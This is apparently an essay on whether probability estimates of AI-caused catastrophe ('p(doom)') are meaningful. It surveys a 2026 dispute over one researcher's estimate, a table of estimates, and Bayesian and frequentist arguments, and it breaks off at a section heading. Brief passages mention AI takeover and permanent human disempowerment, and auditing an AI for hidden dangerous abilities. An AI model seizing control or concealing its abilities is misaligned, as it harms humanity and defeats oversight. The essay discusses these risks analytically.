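# Are probability estimates of catastrophic AI risk meaningful?

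## What the estimates say, and three ways a number can be meaningful

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss, such as humanity losing control of its future. AI researchers, company leaders and experienced forecasters have given estimates from well under 1% to 99.99%. There is no standard method for producing these estimates. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each one reflects the speaker's judgement of how fast AI will develop, how well institutions will govern it, and how hard alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) will be. L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, citing the New York Times, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009.

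For most of the time since, most people who gave a p(doom) estimate were specialists. In September 2026 the general press reported one estimate, and an argument followed about whether such numbers mean anything.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a probability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced the three posts.

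Hubinger put the probability that all humans die by around September 2036 at ">10%". That is a lower bound, so a person who privately thinks 60% could write the same thing. He was speaking for himself, and Financial Express pointed out that Anthropic had not adopted the number. Hubinger later called the risk from present models low. Gaydio, a British radio station, reported his explanation that he was worried about superintelligence, which he expects to arise when AI systems build smarter versions of themselves.

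News coverage left out much of this. L'Express attributed the 10% in ten years to Coxon. The Irish Times attributed it to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, moved the deadline to 2030, and joked that the odds of humans still existing by then were almost 90%. The year seems to come from Coxon's "end of the decade", which is probably also the source of the date in Forlini's (2026) headline, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. A reporter interviewed on PBS kept the number and the deadline but changed "I personally think" to "we think", which made one man's opinion sound like a company's.

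The change of deadline makes a large difference. Suppose the risk were 10% over ten years and equal in each year. The chance of surviving all ten years would be 0.9, and the chance of surviving the 4.3 years to the end of 2030 would be 0.9 raised to the power 0.43, or about 0.956. The risk by the end of 2030 would then be about 4.4%, less than half of what The Irish Times printed. The even spread is an assumption, and Hubinger's actual figure for 2030 would depend on when he expects superintelligence, which he did not say in the post.

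The number spread widely anyway. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

### The estimates in circulation

Hubinger named his event. Many people who give a p(doom) do not, and the word "doom" covers at least three different ones.

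*Extinction* means that all humans die.

*Catastrophe* means that more than 10% of people die within a set period, which is five years in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The paper reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. In the Financial Times, the economist Tim Harford describes another project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems make forecasts about deaths on this scale.

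*Disempowerment* means that humanity permanently loses control of its future, whether or not anyone dies. A 2023 survey of AI researchers combined disempowerment and extinction in a single question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

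Some well-known estimates match none of the three. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His estimate included harm done by people, organisations and states as well as failures of the AI itself. Other estimates in the table below come from a round-up in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

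| Who | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Given or reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | extinction | ten years | September 2026 | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer | 10–20% | extinction | none reported | September 2026 | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | civilisation-scale disaster, misuse included | none | 2025 or earlier | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
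| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | 2025 | Axios |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | unspecified | none reported | September 2026 | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | unspecified | none reported | September 2026 | Axios |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | extinction or disempowerment | none | 2023 | Kauk |
| 241 language models, median | 10% | extinction or disempowerment | none | November 2026 | Kauk |
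| LEAP experts, median | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid | catastrophe | 2050 | May–June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | under 5% | about a billion deaths | 2050 | September 2026 | Harford |

Seven of the ten rows have no deadline. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is missing because he gave no number. He says doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and that any figure would be a wild guess.

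Some of the spread in estimates isn't real disagreement, because the choice of event can change one person's number several-fold. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that if AI systems seized control, a large share of humanity would probably die, but literal extinction seems unlikely. Someone who puts 20% on a takeover and thinks one takeover in four would end in extinction would answer 20% if asked about disempowerment and 5% if asked about extinction. A newspaper could therefore present two people with exactly these views as an alarmist and a moderate. Actual forecasts also vary with the event. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave 2.1% for a catastrophe caused by AI this century and 0.38% for extinction.

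Unstated conditions also make estimates harder to interpret. The LEAP experts' figure for 2050 is five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, so an estimate given without conditions partly reflects a guess about the speed of progress. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that September, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". He states his condition explicitly but doesn't estimate how likely it is, and his claim about disempowerment is confident while his claim about deaths is weaker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a single probability can be informative only when its time horizon, endpoint, evidence and assumptions about how people deploy AI are all clear.

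Still, better definitions would not make everyone agree. Hubinger's estimate is for AI killing all humans by 2036, and AIRO's is for AI killing a billion people by 2050. The first event guarantees the second, so the second must be at least as probable. Hubinger is therefore committed to more than 10% for AIRO's event, but AIRO's forecasters put it under 5%.

Agreement on a number also doesn't show that anybody knows it. The middle 90% of the language models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have published. Even one person's estimate can vary. Hinton's is 10–20% in the table but 50% in a list that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces from Wikipedia.

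### Credence, frequency and chance

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are hard to interpret partly because "10%" can mean three different things, which a fair coin can illustrate. The *chance* of heads is the physical tendency of the coin and the toss to produce heads, whatever anyone thinks about it. The *frequency* is the share of heads in a long run of tosses. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, so someone with no idea which way the coin will fall has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Before the toss, all three are 0.5. Once the coin has landed and is covered by a hand, the chance of heads is no longer 0.5, because the coin already shows one face. The frequency for coins of this sort has not changed. Someone who hasn't looked still has a credence of 0.5, while someone who peeked has a credence of 0 or 1.

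The three differ more for a car accident. If an insurer's records show that 4 in 100 drivers of a certain woman's age crashed last year, that 4% is a frequency for the group. She also drives at night on country roads, and the figure for people who do that might be 9%. Statisticians call each group a reference class, meaning the set of comparable past cases from which someone takes a frequency, and she belongs to many of them. Her own credence might start from either figure and then rise because she knows that her brakes are worn. It is hard to say what would determine the chance that she will crash, in the sense in which the coin had a chance.

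Human extinction caused by AI can happen at most once, nobody would be left to record it, and there is no set of similar civilisations in which to count cases. That rules out a frequency in the direct sense, though whether looser comparisons can supply one is disputed. An objective chance may or may not exist. The outcome depends on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make, and a determinist would add that the chance is already 0 or 1 but unknown. Credences, or degrees of belief, certainly exist, and people usually introduce them with "I personally think".

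Many listeners took Hubinger's 10% as a frequency. Axios compared the remark to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios also observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The comparison is fair about how much danger people will tolerate, but misleading about where the number comes from, because an aircraft estimate would normally rest on test flights, component failures and past accidents.

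### Three questions about one number

Critics of Hubinger's figure tended to speak as if they shared one complaint. They had at least three, and each has its own answer.

*Does the number have any content?* Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and the author of *Prophecy* (2026), writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", which suggests to her that they don't tell us much about the world. An obvious reply is that an estimate tells us the speaker's degree of belief, which a listener can compare with how the speaker behaves. It is harder to settle whether the estimate also tells us something about AI.

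*Does evidence justify it?* In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, argues that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that both are missing for AI extinction. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic could study populations and compare earlier outbreaks, but he argues that AI extinction offers no similar data. He grants that the number expresses a subjective credence, which can be useful for comparing and revising beliefs, and he does not call it meaningless. He objects to publishing it without evidence or expertise to support it.

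*Does it help anyone decide?* Harford doubts that p(doom) figures would help even if they were perfectly accurate. He retells the story of a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast total world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been exactly right, but it didn't cover what they needed to know, which was whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. He asks whether trading p(doom) figures is a good way to begin serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

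Keeping the questions separate resolves some apparent contradictions. Hinton told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" and also that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The remarks fit together well enough if he was first saying roughly what he believes and then admitting that the evidence doesn't settle the number.

Four schools of thought about probability disagree over different parts of this question. Bayesians mainly reject the claim that the number has no content, since on their view a probability is a credence, or degree of belief, and people can have one about a one-off event as easily as about a coin toss. Frequentists deny that the number is justified, because they take probabilities from reference classes and find none here. Critical rationalists, who follow Karl Popper in holding that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, also deny that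 it is justified, but on the broader ground that evidence never makes a theory probable, however many past cases there are. Defenders of imprecise probability accept credences but object to the single figure. Where evidence is thin they would give a range, which changes how the estimate can guide a decision.

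## The Bayesian case: a probability states how strongly someone believes

Bayesians read Hubinger's ">10%" as a report of how strongly he believes something. One worry is that nobody can inspect a belief. A person who has never thought about AI can write 10% as easily as someone who has worked on it for years, and it isn't clear what would make it true that either of them believes 10% rather than 15%.

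In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief by conduct. He wrote that the degree of a belief is roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it" (quoted in Joyce, *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, 1998). The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this precise with bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For de Finetti, a person's credence in the event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so 10 cents means 10%. The American statistician Leonard Savage extended the idea from bets to choices in general.

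### Dutch books

Some sets of betting prices guarantee a loss. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 95% to no catastrophe. They will pay $0.10 for a ticket that returns $1 if there is a catastrophe, and $0.95 for a ticket that returns $1 if there isn't. The two tickets cost $1.05 together, but only one will pay out, so the buyer loses five cents whatever happens. If their probabilities were 10% and 85%, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from them for $0.95 and collect $1, and they would again lose five cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

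Credences are *coherent* if they obey three rules: no probability is below 0, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem that prices breaking any of these rules permit a Dutch book. It also gives the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, that prices obeying all three rules do not permit one, given some limits on which bets are allowed.

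The theorem is correct, but it's less clear why it should matter to anyone. A person can refuse to bet. A careless bookmaker could also take the wrong side of both trades, giving the incoherent person a sure gain of five cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". He answers this second objection by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent people would then also accept bets that guarantee them a gain, and only incoherent people would be open to a sure loss.

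Ramsey's own point holds up better against these objections. Someone who pays $1.05 for the two tickets has valued the same dollar at two different prices because of how a bookmaker packaged it. Joyce accepts that reading but thinks it falls short, because it shows only that the person's preferences are flawed, not that their beliefs are flawed as a description of the world.

### Accuracy instead of money

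To find a fault in the beliefs themselves, Joyce needed a measure of how far a credence lies from the truth, and forecasters already had some. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, (x − p)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores about 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't. Lower is better on both measures. The Brier score for one event never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite if the forecaster gave 0% to an event that then happens.

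Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting their real credence. The proof for the Brier score is short. Let b be the real credence and p the reported one. The forecaster expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability b and p² with probability 1 − b, so the expected penalty is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The squared term is zero when p = b and positive otherwise, so any other report makes the expected penalty larger.

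Scoring rules that look reasonable can fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the catastrophe happens, 0 if it doesn't), someone who believed the risk was 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% and only 0.10 for reporting 0%. A forecasting contest that used this rule would push people with that belief to report no risk.

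Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. An estimate, unlike a guess, is judged by how close it comes to the true value. One can sensibly estimate that a baseball player will get 3.27 hits in ten at-bats, even though the actual number must be whole. Joyce argues that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible world.

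Suppose the person with credences of 10% in catastrophe and 95% in no catastrophe changes them to 7.5% and 92.5%. If the catastrophe happens, the average Brier penalty on the two credences falls from 0.856250 to 0.855625. If it doesn't, the average falls from 0.006250 to 0.005625. The improvement is tiny, but it occurs in both cases and doesn't depend on a bookmaker.

Joyce's proof covers every measure of inaccuracy that satisfies six conditions, and critics dispute these conditions. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher argues that two of them are implausible and that the proof fails without them. The result still holds for the Brier score, but Maher doubts that it must hold for every acceptable measure of inaccuracy.

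### How evidence moves a credence

Coherence governs a person's credences at one moment. For changes over time, Bayesians add Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

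Suppose someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% learns that auditors will test whether a leading AI system hides dangerous abilities. They think the auditors have a 60% chance of finding hidden abilities if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the auditors find them, the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, and the credence rises to 25%. If the auditors find nothing, the ratio is 40% over 80%, or a half, and the credence falls to about 5%. To be coherent, anyone who plans to become more worried after a bad result must also plan to become less worried after a good one.

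The rules of probability can catch errors that are hard to see. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80% chance. After such an attack happens, the sceptic moves to one in a thousand and the worried person to 10.2%. The example shows how numbers can reveal where two people differ, but the sceptic's update is too large. Learning that an event with a 1% probability has happened can multiply the sceptic's estimate by at most 100, which would raise it to one in 10,000.

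But the sceptic's numbers are incoherent. If there is a 1% chance of an attack after which the risk would be one in a thousand, the risk today is at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated total. With those starting numbers, an attack could raise the sceptic's estimate to at most one in 10,000. Hickman's text describes the shift as tenfold, which would have been coherent, so the "one in a thousand" is probably a slip. Readers can find this error only because the sceptic gave numbers instead of writing "very unlikely" throughout.

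People can also identify in advance what evidence would change their estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and identified 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk.

### Alexander's defence of numbers for unique events

None of this requires an event to be repeatable. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to events that can't be repeated, and discusses elections, Mars landings and the destruction of humanity by AI.

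He first argues that words are too vague to express how unlikely something is. Everyone accepts that an expert may call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely". But a landing on Pluto or a trip to the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, and a space agency would want to know how unlikely the expert thinks the Mars landing is. Using more adjectives to separate these cases would just recreate a percentage scale with less precise labels.

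He then distinguishes a probability from the amount of knowledge behind it. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin weighted in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has labelled "heads" and "tails" at random. The answer is the same in all three cases because 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much study went into it can ask. Defenders of imprecise probability think the credence itself should be a range that reflects the difference in evidence.

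Alexander's most concrete argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. If they give a president a 17% chance of being impeached, he argues, that number is more useful than an arbitrary one such as 38%. Events to which they give 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their estimates would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. If someone insists that 17% still isn't a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

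This argument is persuasive about impeachments, but Alexander extends it to a 20% shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions that were settled soon enough to score. Whether its skill carries over to forecasts that far ahead is an empirical question that the argument doesn't settle.

Alexander also rejects the complaint that people use p(doom) as a substitute for reasoning. He argues that reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives 20% to a global catastrophe is like reporting that climatologists believe in global warming, because both point listeners to arguments they can read. Both statements do report what experts believe, but Bengio's estimate is a weaker reason to defer, since climatologists largely agree about warming while AI researchers disagree about doom.

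Bayesians also argue that people who refuse to give a number still act on one. Suppose a government that wants the best expected result could spend $10 billion to prevent with certainty an AI disaster whose harm it values at $10 trillion. If it declines, it is acting as if the disaster's probability were below 0.1%. Hickman makes a version of this argument against the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They also described the risk as negligible, which is itself an estimate.

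The argument proves less than its defenders sometimes suggest. Declining the measure reveals only an upper limit on the probability the government assigns to the catastrophe, not a specific number. To infer even that limit, an observer must know how bad the government considers the loss and whether it expects the measure to work. The argument also depends on the government weighing probabilities at all, which critical rationalists deny anyone has to do. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Vaden Masrani proposes choosing whichever option best survives criticism.

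### Betting on the end of the world

The betting interpretation is hard to apply to human extinction. The tickets in the Dutch book above were on a catastrophe, which leaves survivors to collect. A ticket that pays $1 if everyone dies is worthless to its holder, so someone certain of extinction and someone who dismisses the idea should both refuse to pay a cent for it, and the price they would pay no longer measures how strongly they believe it will happen.

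Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks extinction by AI is fanciful, found a partial way around this problem with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects it. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface that day. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can use the $100 before then even if he turns out to be right.

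If a dollar in 2030 were worth as much to Yudkowsky as a dollar in 2017, he would break even when $100 equals $200 times the probability of survival, which puts extinction at 50%. Most people prefer money sooner, though. Let r be the yearly real return that someone would demand for waiting if the world were sure to survive. Over 13 years the break-even probability of extinction is then

1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

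At a real interest rate of 2% a year, the implied probability of apocalypse is about 35%. At 5.5% it is roughly zero, because interest alone would double $100 in 13 years. Caplan therefore describes the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

Even inferring 35% from the wager reads too much into it. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at 2%, he would do better with the bank than with Caplan whatever he believed about the risk, since both debts disappear if the world ends. According to the terms, he was also trying to exploit Caplan's record of never losing a public bet to keep the world in existence. The wager shows that the two disagree, which was already public, but it barely constrains either one's credence.

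Interest rates matter less in a shorter bet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Doubling money in under four years takes a return of at least 19% a year, so for someone who needs only a 2% annual return to wait for the money, the break-even probability is about 46%. Colbourn's acceptance is better evidence of a high credence than Yudkowsky's was, although the sum is small enough that Colbourn may have had other reasons to accept.

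Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their view seriously. This argument has some force against someone who expects to be dead by 2030, but almost none against Hubinger's 10% estimate. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk means about a 1% chance each year of never having to repay, which justifies accepting roughly one extra percentage point of interest.

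Others have bet on an event they could survive, so either side can collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two partners staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the odds are 4 to 1, so the break-even probability is 60,000 divided by 300,000, or 20%. But an extra dollar matters less to people in a boom of that size, so MacAskill's side may need a credence above 20% for the bet to be worthwhile. Explosive growth is also a different event from doom, so someone could expect the growth and still dismiss the risk of doom.

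### Where the starting number comes from

Bayes' rule starts from the credence a person holds before taking in the evidence, which Bayesians call a *prior*. Coherence allows almost any prior. One person can assign 0.1% to AI catastrophe and 99.9% to no catastrophe, another can assign 90% and 10%, and no bookmaker can exploit either of them. If both accept a likelihood ratio of 3 for the auditors' discovery, the first moves to about 0.3% and the second to about 96%.

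Bayesians reply that enough evidence eventually outweighs the prior. Nine independent discoveries of that strength would raise the first person's estimate from 0.1% to above 90%. This reply works well for coins and medical tests, where observations are plentiful. It is weaker for AI catastrophe, because the decisive observation is the catastrophe itself and people disagree about how strongly earlier signs count as evidence.

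Treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different probabilities of doom depending on how one lists the possibilities. Alexander argues that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should be at 50%, which is the result if the two possibilities are doom and no doom. If the possibilities are extinction, disempowerment without extinction, and neither, existential catastrophe gets two thirds. If doom requires four independent safeguards to fail, and each has an even chance of failing, doom gets one sixteenth, or about 6%. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a layered model of this general kind and argues that indifference implies a higher probability of doom than one might first suppose, because of how the layers relate to one another.

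Alexander doesn't rely much on the 50%, because nobody has zero knowledge. People know that most technologies have not destroyed the world, which he thinks should give a low prior. They also know that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so counting technologies isn't enough to set the prior. How far to move from the count is a matter of judgement that the probability axioms don't settle. The accuracy argument is little help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes that the argument readily explains why credences should be coherent, but that it is harder to explain why they should be proportioned to the evidence.

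The Bayesian case therefore answers the charge that "10%" has no content, because anyone who states that number is committed to other numbers, and a listener can catch them breaking those commitments. It doesn't follow that the listener should believe 10% too. For deciding that, the likelihood ratio is more useful, because someone with a different prior can examine it and apply it to their own prior. Of two people who both say 25%, one may have started at 10% and met evidence that favours doom by 3 to 1, while the other started at 1% and met evidence that favours it by 33 to 1. The second person has much more alarming evidence, but a listener can't tell that from the 25% alone.

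## The frequentist case: without comparable events no number is warranted

If an insurer says that a driver has a 4% chance of crashing this year, a sceptic can ask for the claims records and count the crashes. Frequentists think that count is what makes the number a probability. A degree of belief without such records may be coherent, but they don't consider it a probability.

The Victorian logician John Venn studied the proportion of boys among births and concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*). He rejected the rival view of probability as a science of belief, writing that it "seems to break down at every point" (quoted in Hájek, *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, 2023). The mathematician Richard von Mises held that the phrase "probability of death", when applied to a single man, "has no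 meaning at all for us", even if doctors know everything about his health.

This view is attractive because the probabilities it accepts can be checked against events. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers, each with a 4% annual crash rate, and the crashes are independent. It should expect about 4,000 crashes a year, and the total should almost always fall between 3,800 and 4,200. If 5,000 drivers crash, the insurer had the wrong rate. Hubinger's estimate can't be tested this way. If humans are still alive in 2036, that outcome will fit both his 10% and a sceptic's 0.1%. A strict frequentist therefore wouldn't call his number too high or too low, because there is no series of cases for it to describe.

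### Finite and infinite series

Frequentists have to say which series they mean, and Alan Hájek has attacked both of the usual answers.

Finite frequentists define the probability of an outcome as its share among the actual members of a class. Hájek's *"Mises redux" — Redux* (1996) gives fifteen arguments against this definition. Some of the main difficulties arise even with a coin. A coin that nobody ever tosses has no probability of heads, a coin tossed only once has a probability of either 0 or 1, however it is weighted, and no coin tossed an odd number of times can be fair. The results for AI are equally odd. As far as anyone knows, the class of civilisations that have built superintelligence is empty, so extinction by superintelligence has no probability today, but the probability would become 1 if humans built it and died as a result.

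The definition also produces probabilities where there shouldn't be any. Hájek groups himself with the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle in Santa Monica. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, but it would be strange to conclude that he has a 50% probability of being under seven feet. Proportions in a group can tell us about a member only if there is some reason to group those cases together.

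Hypothetical frequentists replace the actual cases with an imaginary endless series, and define the probability of heads as the limit that the share of heads would approach in it. Von Mises called a suitable series a *collective* and imposed two conditions. The share of each outcome must approach a limit, and no rule for selecting tosses before seeing their results may change that limit. A series that alternates heads, tails, heads, tails forever meets the first condition, since the share of heads approaches one half. It fails the second, because the odd-numbered tosses are all heads and a gambler who bet only on those could always win.

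On this version, a coin tossed only three times can still be fair, but the definition has serious problems. Any finite record is compatible with any limit, so even a thousand observed tosses strictly put no constraint on the probability. The limit also depends on the order of the cases. Listing the whole numbers in their usual order gives even numbers a limiting frequency of one half, but listing them as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number only in every fourth place, gives one quarter. And since all real groups are finite, von Mises' rule makes "probability of death" meaningless for a million people as well as for one.

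To give human extinction from AI a hypothetical frequency, someone would have to describe an endless series of Earths and decide what they have in common. They might all have the companies and laws of 2026, or share only the invention of computers. The limiting frequency of extinction could differ greatly between the two series, and no observation would reveal it for either.

Steeger (2024), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, reports a rough consensus among philosophers of probability that frequentism fails as an account of what probabilities are, but defends a modest use for a hypothetical endless series of trials. On this proposal, the limiting frequency in such a series describes something real inexactly, as a smooth curve on a map describes a coastline. That seems a reasonable account of what insurers do, but it doesn't help with AI extinction, where there is no finite record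 for the limit to approximate.

### Propensities

Karl Popper wanted objective probabilities for single events, partly because physicists use them. When physicists say that a particular radium atom has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years, they appear to be talking about that atom. In the 1950s Popper gave up the frequency view, as Rosenthal recounts in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (2006), and proposed that a probability is a tendency of an experimental arrangement to produce a certain outcome. This tendency, or *propensity*, belongs to the whole set-up, which for a die includes the throw and the table.

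If AI development has a propensity to end in extinction, Hubinger's 10% could be an estimate of that propensity, and could be right or wrong even though extinction can happen only once. But Popper held two versions of the propensity theory, which have different implications for AI.

In his earlier version, a propensity belongs to repeatable conditions and appears in the frequencies those conditions produce over many trials. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this assumes that the conditions are stable, since unstable ones might not produce a settled frequency. AI development fits this assumption poorly, because companies change their methods from one model to the next and governments pass new laws in between. The estimates can also change the conditions. Darren Jones cited Hubinger when he called for a treaty that would change the risk Hubinger was estimating.

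Popper later dropped the requirement of repetition and attached propensities to the whole physical situation at a given moment. He welcomed their instability, writing that past situations determine "changing propensities" and that people's wishes and efforts contribute to them (excerpts in *A World of Propensities*, 2013). This fits AI development rather well, since there could be one propensity for extinction today and another after the next election. But it is difficult to find out what that propensity is. Physicists know a radium atom's propensity to decay because they have observed enormous numbers of identical atoms, whereas nobody can observe this month's AI industry more than once. Donald Gillies, a philosopher who accepts propensities for repeatable conditions, objects that claims about single-case propensities can't be tested and are therefore metaphysics.

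*Single Case Probabilities and the Social World* (1999) recommends Popper's theory to social scientists, who study both individual people and totals and need to relate the two. But a sociologist studying one person's unemployment can normally work from the unemployment rate, whereas AI extinction is a single case with no other cases from which to calculate a rate.

### One driver, several accident rates

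Even plentiful records may not give a single probability for one person. The driver described earlier belongs to an age group with a 4% crash rate, but people who drive where and when she does have a 9% rate, so her probability of crashing seems to depend on which group someone picks. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

The insurer could use the narrowest class that fits her, but that leaves few drivers to count. Suppose it finds 40 drivers of her age who drive the same model of car at night on country roads, and one of them crashed last year. The rate is 2.5%, but a sample that small is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 13%. Adding more details shrinks the class further, until it contains only her and has no history except her own. The analyst has to choose how much similarity to give up for a larger sample, and the records don't determine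 that choice.

Bayesians have sometimes treated the reference class problem as one for frequentists alone. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that Bayesians can escape it only by giving up the reason for credences to guide decisions. If coherence is the only requirement, the driver may put her risk at 4%, 9% or 60%, and the problem doesn't arise because nothing connects her credence to the records. But then it is unclear why she should consult her credence before deciding whether to drive. If Bayesians also require credences to match known frequencies, as most people would want, they have to choose between 4% and 9%, just as frequentists do.

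Hájek argues that part of the puzzle disappears once people treat every probability as conditional. The driver's risk is 4% given her age and 9% given the roads she drives on, and these figures are as compatible as her distances from two different towns. He concedes that this doesn't settle which figure she should act on.

The same dispute has come up in medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should read a probability about an individual patient as a credence. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the real difficulty, because the doctor still has to decide which objective facts about the patient should count. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, show that statistical methods can reduce the problem across many predictions, although they can't solve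 it for any one of them. That helps an insurer with a million policies, but not someone estimating the risk of AI extinction, who has only one prediction to make.

Hájek's argument applies to Alexander's prior for AI. Alexander began from the observation that most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a frequency in a class he chose. He could have chosen weapons, or inventions that improve themselves, and started with a different prior.

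### Narayanan and Kapoor's empirical objection

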